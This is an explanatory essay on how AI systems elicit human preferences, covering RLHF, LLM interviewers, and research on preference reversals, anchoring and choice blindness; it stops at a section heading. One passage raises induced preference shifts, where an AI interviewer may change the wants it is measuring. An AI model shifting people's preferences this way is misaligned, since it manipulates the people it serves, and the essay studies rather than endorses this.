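# AI-mediated preference elicitation: whether it captures what people want, and how it shapes what they want

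## How AI systems find out what people want

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers, by asking, by offering choices or by observing what the person does. Pollsters, market researchers and doctors have long done this without AI. AI systems now do a good deal of it by interviewing people, offering them pairs of options, predicting decisions they have not yet made and drafting statements on their behalf. In AI-mediated elicitation, an AI system chooses the questions, interprets the answers or predicts answers that people have not given.

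People's instructions to an AI system can leave out preferences that matter to them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an AI agent, a program that acts on a person's behalf, to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick a ticket that has an extremely long layover and may be non-refundable. The traveller would have ruled out such a ticket but never thought to mention it.

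A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether it shows in choices, in words or only in thought. The traveller gave the agent a stated preference, which is one reported in words or ratings. If the agent had instead found from old bookings that the traveller always paid extra to avoid a night in an airport, it would have had a revealed preference, which is one inferred from choices. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference to economics in 1938 as a way to study consumers without measuring their satisfaction directly. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because people leave things out when they say what they want, as the flight shows, and their choices can come from habit, tiredness or whatever is within reach. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, describes an imaginary smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers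 that the person prefers Doritos, though they might prefer healthier food.

To act on a preference, a machine needs it in a form it can compute with. In value learning, an AI system learns from people what it should aim at. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Suppose the traveller would pay $20 to avoid each hour of waiting. A reward function could then score each itinerary by taking the negative of its price and subtracting $20 per hour of layover. A $900 ticket with a 22-hour layover scores −1,340, while a $1,100 ticket with a 3-hour layover scores higher, at −1,160. With the $20 set to zero, the same function would always pick the cheapest ticket. Much of AI-mediated elicitation consists of estimating values that people haven't stated, such as the $20 in this example.

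### Comparing two outputs

The most influential method requires little of people, who only choose the better of two short examples of a system's behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a reward function. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted to maximise its current estimate of the reward. A person watched pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which clip was better. A neural network adjusted the reward estimate to fit all the comparisons so far, and the agent kept training against the new estimate.

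The person only judged pairs, one every three to five seconds, for a total of several hundred to several thousand judgments. The system chose which pairs to show, favouring those on which several versions of the reward estimate differed most. It also assigned a reward to everything the agent did, though people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

Chatbot developers adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, a labeller compares two replies to the same prompt, often on a scale of five or eight points that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce even these graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred that reply to the other, and both may be wrong.

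The step from clicks to numbers relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Each option has a hidden score, here its reward r, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the rewards are equal, the gap is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the chance that a person chooses A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the gap that best fits people's choices. If they chose A 73 times in 100, that gap is about 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because the formula uses only the gap, rewards of 1 and 0 give the same predictions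 as rewards of 101 and 100, so the rewards do not measure how much anybody wants anything in absolute terms.

In the formula, rA and rB are fixed before anyone asks the question, and each answer is a noisy measurement of them. This is the discovery assumption, that preferences exist before elicitation and elicitation only measures them. Researchers rarely state it explicitly, but *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) does, positing a "unique true utility function" for the person and an error-free elicitation process.

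*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two of the several ways people can break the assumption. First, someone may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, typically because a different quality stands out in each pair. No three numbers can reproduce that cycle. Second, people differ from one another. If half the labellers always choose A and the other half always choose B, the pooled data show an even split, and the model gives A and B equal rewards, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distinct groups, so labellers have to rank three or more replies to make that possible.

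Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those comparisons out of the data. To allow for mistakes, they also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which would lower the 73% above to about 71%. Both choices are sensible engineering, but they discard the information that someone couldn't rank two clips, and they treat a change of mind the same as a mistake.

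How much this matters depends on how literally one takes the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation, not a claim that human values really are single numbers. That seems fair, and the approximation may do little harm while people's answers stay roughly stable. Lambert is more concerned in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, arguing that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the interface frames the comparison. Developers then optimise heavily for the resulting number, which magnifies any errors it contains.

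### Interviewing

A conversation can carry more information about what a person wants than a click. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 question people about their preferences. They gave the model a short description of a domain, such as recommending online articles, and it wrote a question, which the person answered in free text. For five minutes, the model kept writing new questions based on the whole exchange so far. It then used the transcript to estimate the probability that the person would answer "yes" to a new case, and the researchers compared these estimates with the person's own answers.

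The researchers tried three styles of question. In the first, the model invented a concrete example, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and asked whether the person would read it. In the second, it could ask only yes-or-no questions. In the third, it asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person had and what made them captivating. One of the test domains was moral, and concerned when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. In every test, the person answered questions for a few minutes, while the model decided which topics came up and inferred what the person would want in cases they hadn't discussed. That inference takes some guessing, because someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis, to use the researchers' example, may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve.

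Other systems turn the conversation into a written profile. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs its interviewer to ask one question per turn, offer ready-made levels such as a scale from 1 to 5, and then list the user's preferences with the evidence for each. A second assistant, which has no contact with the user, works from that list. The interviewer leaves out any topic on which the user voiced no strong preference, so the second assistant cannot tell whether the user was indifferent or was never asked. Interviews can also provide data for research. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 users and then sorted each under a single main wish.

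Work on AI interviewers also relies on the discovery assumption, that users already have the preferences being elicited. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) likens the interviewer to a player of 20 Questions, a game in which the other player already has an object in mind. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) build the same assumption into training. They remove the answers from a user profile one by one and teach a model to ask the questions that would restore them. But a real user may have no finished profile to restore. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out in *Beyond expert users* that a novice who wants hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth. In that case, any answer about it would be a constructed preference, formed at the time of asking.

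### Predicting from past choices

An AI system can also infer what a person wants from a record of what they have done, without asking questions. Ellis and Huang tested a simple version of this. Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain sum against a chance of a larger one. One AI agent received only these choices (revealed preferences) and then chose for the participant in 13 new pairs. A second agent received only the participant's written description of how they liked to choose (stated preferences). The participants also decided the new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use their answers to evaluate both agents.

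In the first arrangement, the participant makes 13 decisions and the agent infers a rule that connects them, but many rules will fit. A participant who takes the certain sum may dislike risk, may have misread the odds, or may follow a rule of thumb such as "never accept a chance of nothing", and each of these would lead to different choices if the lotteries changed. The agent must also assume that the participant's preferences haven't changed since the earlier choices. That assumption is much riskier for a ten-year shopping history than for two sets of lotteries in one sitting.

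### Drafting a statement for a group

Elicitation can aim to produce a text that many people would endorse. Each member of a group writes down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several candidate statements, and a model estimates how each member would rank them. An aggregation rule then combines these predicted rankings to choose a winner. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built for discussion groups, works roughly like this and takes the winning draft back to the members for criticism.

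Researchers can also use a language model instead of people to rank statements. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the model plays a persona with a given background and values. It reads a batch of statements on a topic, each labeled with a four-letter code, and picks the few that the persona would like most and least. After several such rounds, it ranks the remaining statements. The instructions include a warning, in capitals, not to list the codes in the order in which they appear, since that order could be mistaken for the persona's preferences.

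### Preferences in place of values

Researchers often describe this as aligning AI with human values, but they collect preferences, which can differ from values. For example, someone who cares a great deal about honesty may still rank a flattering reply above a blunt one after a long day.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, audited how the field handles the difference between preferences and values. Starting from four heavily cited papers, including the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, they gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and kept 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Two annotators read each paper against a list of 13 questions. The question of whether a paper defined "values" was added after the first draft of the list, when the auditors saw how few did. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined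 nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Only 9% worked from principles. Most (91%) named no particular group whose values the system should follow, and just 29 of the 94 reported how many people had rated the outputs. In its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI was unusually frank about whose preferences it had used, saying it had aligned the model to those of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

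Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The annotators agreed on 85% of their judgments about preferences versus principles, and on 75% of those about whether a paper defined values. They agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the audit's finding that 53% treat values as static is weak. All four starting papers train models on human comparisons, and papers that cite them will tend to do the same, so the 82% describes research that grew out of RLHF better than it describes all research on AI and values. The missing definitions are harder to attribute to sampling, because *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, starts with a similar complaint that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

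### Accuracy, influence and authority

When an AI system reports what somebody wants, one can doubt the report on three separate grounds.

A report is accurate if it matches the person's preference. The flight agent was inaccurate in this sense. Testing accuracy requires an independent standard, such as the choices Ellis and Huang's participants made for themselves. If the person had no preference before being asked, it is unclear what that standard should be.

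Influence concerns whether asking people what they want changes their answer. Many of Anthropic's interviewees began by talking about productivity. When the AI interviewer asked what hope lay behind that, a wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family. The follow-up may have uncovered what these people had wanted all along, or it may have encouraged them to give an answer that sounded worthier. If the question produced the new wish, this was an induced preference shift, a change in someone's preferences caused by the system that serves or questions them. An accuracy test can miss such a shift because a system that has moved a person's preferences towards its own prediction will score well.

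Authority concerns whose preferences count and who may act on the result. Fitting one reward function to many people's comparisons involves weighing their preferences against each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as a possible "hidden social welfare function", an unannounced rule for trading one person's wants against another's. More accurate data would not make that rule legitimate or show that the company holding the data should apply it. Anthropic itself reports that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

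## Whether preferences exist before anyone asks

Reward models, AI interviewers and systems that predict people's choices mostly rely on the discovery assumption, which holds that people have stable rankings of their options and that a good procedure measures those rankings without changing them. If both are true, two good procedures can give different answers about the same person only because of measurement error, which can be fixed with more data or a better question.

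One testable consequence of this argument is that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking, a requirement called procedure invariance. For example, someone who chooses A over B should also put a higher price on A. Slovic notes in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, that without such stability nobody can represent a person's preferences as the maximisation of utility, the economist's counterpart to a reward function. If someone's ranking depends on how they are asked, a reward function fitted to their answers will partly reflect the method of asking.

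### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to break procedure invariance. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost identical:

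Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The two psychologists had found earlier that people look mainly at the probabilities when they choose between bets, and mainly at the amounts of money when they price them. So they expected many people to choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair, for imaginary money. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. 127 of them (73%) always reversed their preference, pricing the long shot higher whenever they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 of the 173 never made it. The students also were not indifferent between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight preference)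 to 4 (very strong), those who chose the safer bet rated their preference at about 3.1 on average, whether or not they later reversed it.

A defender of the discovery assumption could attribute this to careless answers. To test that explanation, Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that each person truly prefers one of the two bets, keeps that preference in both tasks, and sometimes makes random mistakes when choosing or pricing.

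| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

If p is the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet, both slip rates cancel out of the algebra and leave

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

With the figures in the table, the right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits, however often people made mistakes. Even at one half, where the model comes closest, it predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common, but one was nearly 14 times as common as the other. The model could be made to fit by assuming that people err more often in one direction when they name prices, but an error that depends on how someone asks is itself a failure of procedure invariance.

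Another experiment used real winnings and only 14 participants, each of whom received long individual instructions. They went through every pair three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third, which was binding. After a participant named his selling price for a bet, a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise he played it. Because his price affected whether he sold but not the amount he was offered, he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes.

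Afterwards the experimenter tried to talk 11 of these men out of it. The last resort was a "money pump". Suppose someone prices the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4, but would rather play the safer bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safer bet, which he likes better, and buys that back for $4. The experimenter now has both bets back and $3 of the man's money, and can repeat the cycle. Six men changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after they had seen the pump. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. The nine who gave way may have discovered what they really preferred, or they may have got tired of arguing.

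### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

Sceptics can easily dismiss experiments on students playing for small sums. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where patrons played with chips worth 25 cents. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet they set a higher selling price on the long shot 88% of the time, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot above it.

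The economists David Grether and Charles Plott took the result seriously and tried to get rid of it. They wrote in 1979 that, if it held, it suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even simple choices. Slovic recounts that they drew up 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the stakes were too low, that indifferent participants had no way to show it, that people named high prices out of a habit of bargaining, and that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott added stronger incentives, controlled for income and for the order of the tasks, accepted "indifferent" as an answer and put economists in charge of the sessions, but to their surprise the reversals continued.

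In 1982, another team of economists raised the face value of the payoffs and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. That same year, Robert Reilly placed the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. His participants reversed somewhat less often than Grether and Plott's had, but he conceded that the phenomenon was persistent. Collins and James (2015) still describe it as robust to the changes that Grether and Plott made.

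### How the question gets into the answer

A reversal shows that some part of the discovery argument is wrong, but not which part. One possibility is that people's preferences are circular, so they have no ranking to find. The other is that choosing and pricing elicit different answers from the same person.

The bettor who priced the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4 shows how to tell these apart. If his prices agree with his choices, he is indifferent between the long shot and $7, and between the safer bet and $4. His preferences are then circular, because he prefers the safer bet to the long shot but also prefers $7 to $4. But if he would choose $7 in cash over the long shot, he priced the long shot higher than his choices support, and his preferences need not be circular. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a test of this kind in 1990 and found that only 10% of the reversals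 they observed were circular. In the other 90%, pricing and choosing disagreed, and by far the most common reason was that people priced the long shot too high.

"Too high" here means only higher than the person's choices would support. Slovic cautions that calling a price too high doesn't make the choice the true preference and the price a mistake. This matters for AI systems because most reward models learn from choices between two options. Choices may be the better guide for some purposes, but these experiments don't establish that.

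Slovic and his colleagues attributed the high prices to what they called compatibility. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so someone naming a price tends to start from the payoff and adjust it downwards for the odds, usually by too little. One participant, asked why he had priced a bet so high when he had only 7 chances in 36 of winning, admitted he hadn't been thinking of the odds. If this explanation is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. In a later study, Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

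The explanation also predicts reversals where there is no gamble. In the 1990 study, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years. But when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% priced the later one higher. An experiment that tracked what people looked at on a computer screen found that those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

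Query theory proposes how people form preferences when they have to draw on memory. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to explain why people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. According to the theory, someone pricing a mug silently asks what the reasons are for having it and for not having it, one question at a time. The first question brings up more answers, because attention fades and because the reasons already in mind make it harder to recall opposing ones. A seller starts with the reasons for keeping the mug and a buyer with the reasons for doing without it, so they may arrive at different prices even if they know the same things about mugs.

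To test this, the researchers asked people to list their thoughts as they settled on a price. They scored the order from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that every thought in favour of the object came before every thought against it. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the question they would normally have considered second, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence than the scores alone because it shows that changing the order changes the price. The theory is less useful for explaining choices between bets with all the odds and payoffs printed on the page, where people have little to recall and their choices probably depend mostly on attention.

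Query theory also shows how people can construct a preference without inventing it. The buyer's memories and reasons existed before anyone asked for a price, but the question determined the order in which they came to mind, and therefore how much each one counted.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

If people already have stable valuations, an irrelevant number should not change them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) by showing 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase, under a rule that rewarded honesty. On average, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers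 would pay $16 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest numbers would pay $56.

The students' rankings moved much less than their prices. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the vast majority valued the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors explain this with the example of a shopper who would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. She could say yes or no if asked whether she would buy the average bottle for $25. If she happens to say yes, her later answers have to be consistent with that, so she must value the rare bottle at more than $25. Her prices will then seem to reflect a settled taste, though a different first question would have led to different but equally consistent prices.

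People may not have known what keyboards cost and may have taken the number as a hint. The next experiments therefore used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price, and let participants hear it before they named a price. In one experiment, 132 people first considered whether they would listen to 30 seconds of it again for 10 cents, or for 50 cents, or were given no figure. They then stated the least they would accept for further bursts of 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 cents, and the group given no figure for 44 cents. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, in sensible proportion, but the groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds.

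Other versions raised the stakes tenfold or gave people several starting figures in turn. The first figure influenced the third price more than the figure heard immediately before it, even though each price was for a different noise. This fits the idea that people make their later answers consistent with their first better than the idea that they treat each figure as information.

Later replications cast doubt on the size of the effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a considerably weaker effect than the original. The threefold gap in keyboard prices came from groups of about 11 students each, which is too few to treat the gap as typical.

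Even at full strength, the anchoring results are narrower than they first appear. In one experiment, the starting figure changed how participants traded the noise against money, but not how they ranked it among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or discovering that the milk had gone off. But whether someone would rather have a keyboard or $30 is also a preference, and shopping agents need to know it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In such cases people lack more than a price for the experience, because they cannot rank it above or below having nothing.

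### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Interviewers ask people why they want something and treat the reasons as evidence of what they want. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how much such reasons depend on the actual choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three cases, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

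Participants noticed the switch immediately in 13% of 354 such trials, and in at most 26% when later reports of noticing are included. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat more likely when they could take as long as they liked. Johansson and his colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Some pointed to a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original, such as her smile, when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for switched ones.

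Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that some participants had noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. In a follow-up at supermarket tastings, recounted in Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021), shoppers tasted the jam they had just turned down and explained why they preferred it. Research on the effect continues at Lund University, where Vogel used it in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024) to study how introspection fails without people being aware of it.

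The choice blindness experiment does not prove that preferences are an illusion, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The participants did choose a face, and the study did not test whether they would have chosen the same one again the next day. A person can have a steady preference but remember it poorly or not know where it comes from. Johansson and his colleagues accept that people can form specific and detailed intentions, but caution against taking this for granted in everyday decisions. The result casts more doubt on the practice of confirming a preference by asking for reasons, because if people can justify the opposite of what they chose just as fluently, a fluent justification is weak evidence of what they prefer.

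### Construction, and the case for discovery

Slovic holds that people commonly construct their preferences as they answer questions about them. His review compares this view with two others through a joke about three baseball umpires, which he takes from Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that preferences exist, like body temperature, but people may misreport them. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third, who represents Slovic's view, says the pitches are nothing until he calls them. Simon (2008) repeats another comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

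The third umpire's line is too strong if taken literally. If there were nothing before the call, 95% of business students would not have ranked the keyboard above the trackball, and people would not have charged more for 60 seconds of noise than for 10. Slovic claims that preferences are *often* constructed, which is consistent with these regularities. People build an answer from materials they already have, and the question influences which of them they use. The construction view explains why reversals go mostly in one direction, which random error cannot explain. It is less good at predicting when someone will construct an answer and when they will remember one.

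The most developed reply came from Plott, the economist who had failed to get rid of the reversals. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but an unfamiliar task brings out all sorts of biases. Given good incentives and enough experience, people arrive at considered choices that reflect their stable preferences. On this account, a reversal in a laboratory is a beginner's mistake and is weak evidence about how someone chooses the groceries they buy every week.

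Market experiments give the hypothesis some support. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in markets and in individual decisions. They observed reversals in people's first auction. Slovic reports that they and another pair of economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. If practice removes an inconsistency, it is natural to think that the answer people give after practice is their real preference.

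But practice can also teach people to be consistent without revealing a preference they already had. Ariely and his co-authors point out that the bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids to the market price, and so to one another. They ran their own auctions for the unpleasant noise, in groups of six to eight. They had given every member of a group the same starting figure, either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds the bids within each group drew closer together, but the two sets of groups stayed apart. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the groups that started from a dollar and 8 cents in those that started from 10 cents.

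This suggests a sharper test than whether practice makes people consistent. If people are discovering a preference, those who start from different places should end up at the same one, but in the noise auctions they did not. Plott could fairly answer that 25 minutes of naming prices for listening to a screech is not the kind of experience he meant. Later replications also found weaker anchoring, so the gap between the groups might well be smaller in a repeat. However, in their own tests over several years, Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of standard decision theory often persisted when people repeated a task for real money, in some cases in markets.

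Kahneman objected to the hypothesis on different grounds, comparing it to a theory of vision that explained only illusions and treated accurate sight as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance even when they judge it correctly. Similarly, whatever leads people to overprice long shots presumably also affects their answers when their prices and choices agree. Consistent answers therefore need a psychological explanation too, and an underlying preference is only one possible one.

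In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott also defends the theory of rational choice on grounds that don't depend on what goes on in anyone's head. The theory can be rejected when tested directly, Plott says, but economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. This is a good argument for using the theory to predict the price of wheat, since individual quirks may cancel out or matter little. But an AI agent that books a flight for one traveller can't average over many people.

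### The inner rational agent

People may have coherent preferences even if their behaviour doesn't show them. Many economists who advise governments on how to help people choose better assume this. They treat inconsistent choices as the result of true preferences combined with psychological errors, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a human being as an inner rational agent with perfectly coherent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed.

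Suppose a cafeteria customer picks cake when cake is displayed first and fruit when fruit is displayed first. To purify this preference, an economist has to identify one of the choices as a mistake. But the customer knows what both foods are and makes no logical error. Even someone with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control might feel more like eating cake when it comes first. Correcting errors of reasoning yields a stable preference only if one already existed, which is what the method was supposed to show. Infante and his co-authors object that economists count sensitivity to context as a mistake without saying what the person got wrong. They accept that people do make mistakes, such as buying a food without knowing that it contains something they are allergic to.

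Kahneman disagreed in a 2015 email exchange that Sugden later published. He accepted that people's choices depend on context, but wrote that people also have views about which contexts bring out their "true self". Most would say that they are more themselves when calm and when they have had time to think. As an example, he described how some people who would not replace a lost theatre ticket would still buy one after losing the same amount in cash. When he and Tversky asked about the lost ticket first and the lost cash second, people often switched from not buying to buying. When they asked in the opposite order, people stayed with buying. Kahneman inferred that people regard the answer about cash as the truer one.

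He did not think this always works. In another well-known problem, people choose differently between the same two public health programmes depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. When people were shown their conflicting answers, they were "dumbfounded", in Kahneman's word, and had no sense that either answer was closer to what they really thought. He accepted that in such cases there is no true preference to find.

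This proposal seems the best available answer to the 2016 critique, because it lets people say which of their answers they stand by and allows that they may not be able to. Its weakness is the evidence, which Kahneman described as informal. The ticket result could also come from people trying to look consistent after giving an answer that was easier to defend. Sugden replied that the proposal works only if people's views about their true selves are stable and predictable, and that assuming this means assuming latent preferences again at a higher level. By the end, the two men agreed that their disagreement was largely factual, about how often people have such views and how stable those views are.

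### Familiar choices and new ones

Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) describes a range of positions rather than a yes-or-no answer. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning they already hold a well-formed opinion on the exact question and the researcher only has to ask it carefully. At the other end, they have only basic values, a few general commitments from which they must work out an answer on the spot. In between, they have settled views on some aspects of a question but not on others. Fischhoff thought articulated values more likely where a matter is familiar, has consequences people have experienced themselves, and has given them reason and time to think about it.

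A regular coffee drinker is likely to have a preference between black and white coffee before anyone asks. People surveyed about what they would pay to protect wetlands or groundwater are much less likely to have an answer ready. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, lists the complaints that such surveys leave out important information, record intentions rather than behaviour, and produce results that depend on context. According to the summary of an American research grant on Grantome, people may care about a clean environment or their own health and yet be unable to make even simple trade-offs between such things, let alone put a dollar figure on them. If a survey demands a figure, they will give one anyway, even though they had none before being asked. *Measuring Labile Values*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, warns that the person asking can introduce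 random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgments.

People have to be familiar with the task as well as with the thing they are valuing. The casino patrons in Las Vegas knew a good deal about gambling, yet they still reversed their preferences, choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other. Gamblers regularly choose bets but hardly ever sell them, so pricing a bet may have been new to them.

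Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences by how long they last. Immediate wants come and go with hunger, tiredness and temptation. Practical goals are steadier, though people often change how they pursue them. Commitments tied to identity last longer, and broad values such as security and benevolence last longest. If that is right, a system could assume fairly safely that someone will still care about their family next year, but not that they will still want the same holiday. That doesn't mean the system should rely on broad values alone, since a travel agent can't work out from a client's concern for security whether to book an aisle seat.

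Kanwal and Tran also point to evidence against the second premise of the discovery argument, that asking people about their preferences doesn't change them. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Elicitation would then alter preferences most among people who hadn't made up their minds, who are also the people who most need it.

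These results don't prove that people have no preferences before they are asked. A stable preference combined with one misleading way of asking would also produce reversals. The experimenters also chose close cases. The two bets in the 1971 pair differ by one cent in average value. If the safer bet paid $40 instead of $4, few people would put a higher price on the long shot. Someone may rank most options firmly but have no ranking among those that are close together. The experiments show that such gaps exist and that people still give definite, confident answers within them. They don't measure how wide the gaps are for the decisions that people now hand over to AI systems.

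A system could test whether a preference already exists by asking about it in more than one way, for instance with a choice first and a price later. If the answers conflict, the person probably has no firm preference, and averaging the answers would only hide that. If they agree, the evidence for a prior preference is stronger but not conclusive, because people remember what they said and try to be consistent with it. Lichtenstein and Slovic put an hour of other work between the choices and the prices, which is longer than most chatbot conversations.

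## How accurately AI systems capture preferences

An AI system's account of what someone wants can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Researchers use four standards: whether the account predicts the person's later choices, whether different elicitation methods agree, whether the person gives the same answers when asked again, and whether the person endorses the account after reading it.

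Suppose an office worker orders a burger on 16 of 20 working days and a salad on the other four, but tells anyone who asks that she prefers salad. Her orders and her stated preference are both stable from month to month. An AI assistant that relied on her orders would conclude that she prefers burgers and correctly predict 80% of next month's lunches, but she would reject that conclusion as soon as she read it. An assistant that relied on her stated preference would reach a conclusion she endorses, but correctly predict only 20% of her lunches. A caterer deciding how much beef to buy needs the first assistant, while the worker probably needs the second if she wants help with her diet.

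None of the four standards can serve as the final test of the others. Preference reversals show that two reasonable methods can give conflicting results for the same person, and participants in the choice blindness experiment endorsed faces they had just rejected.

### Past choices against written instructions

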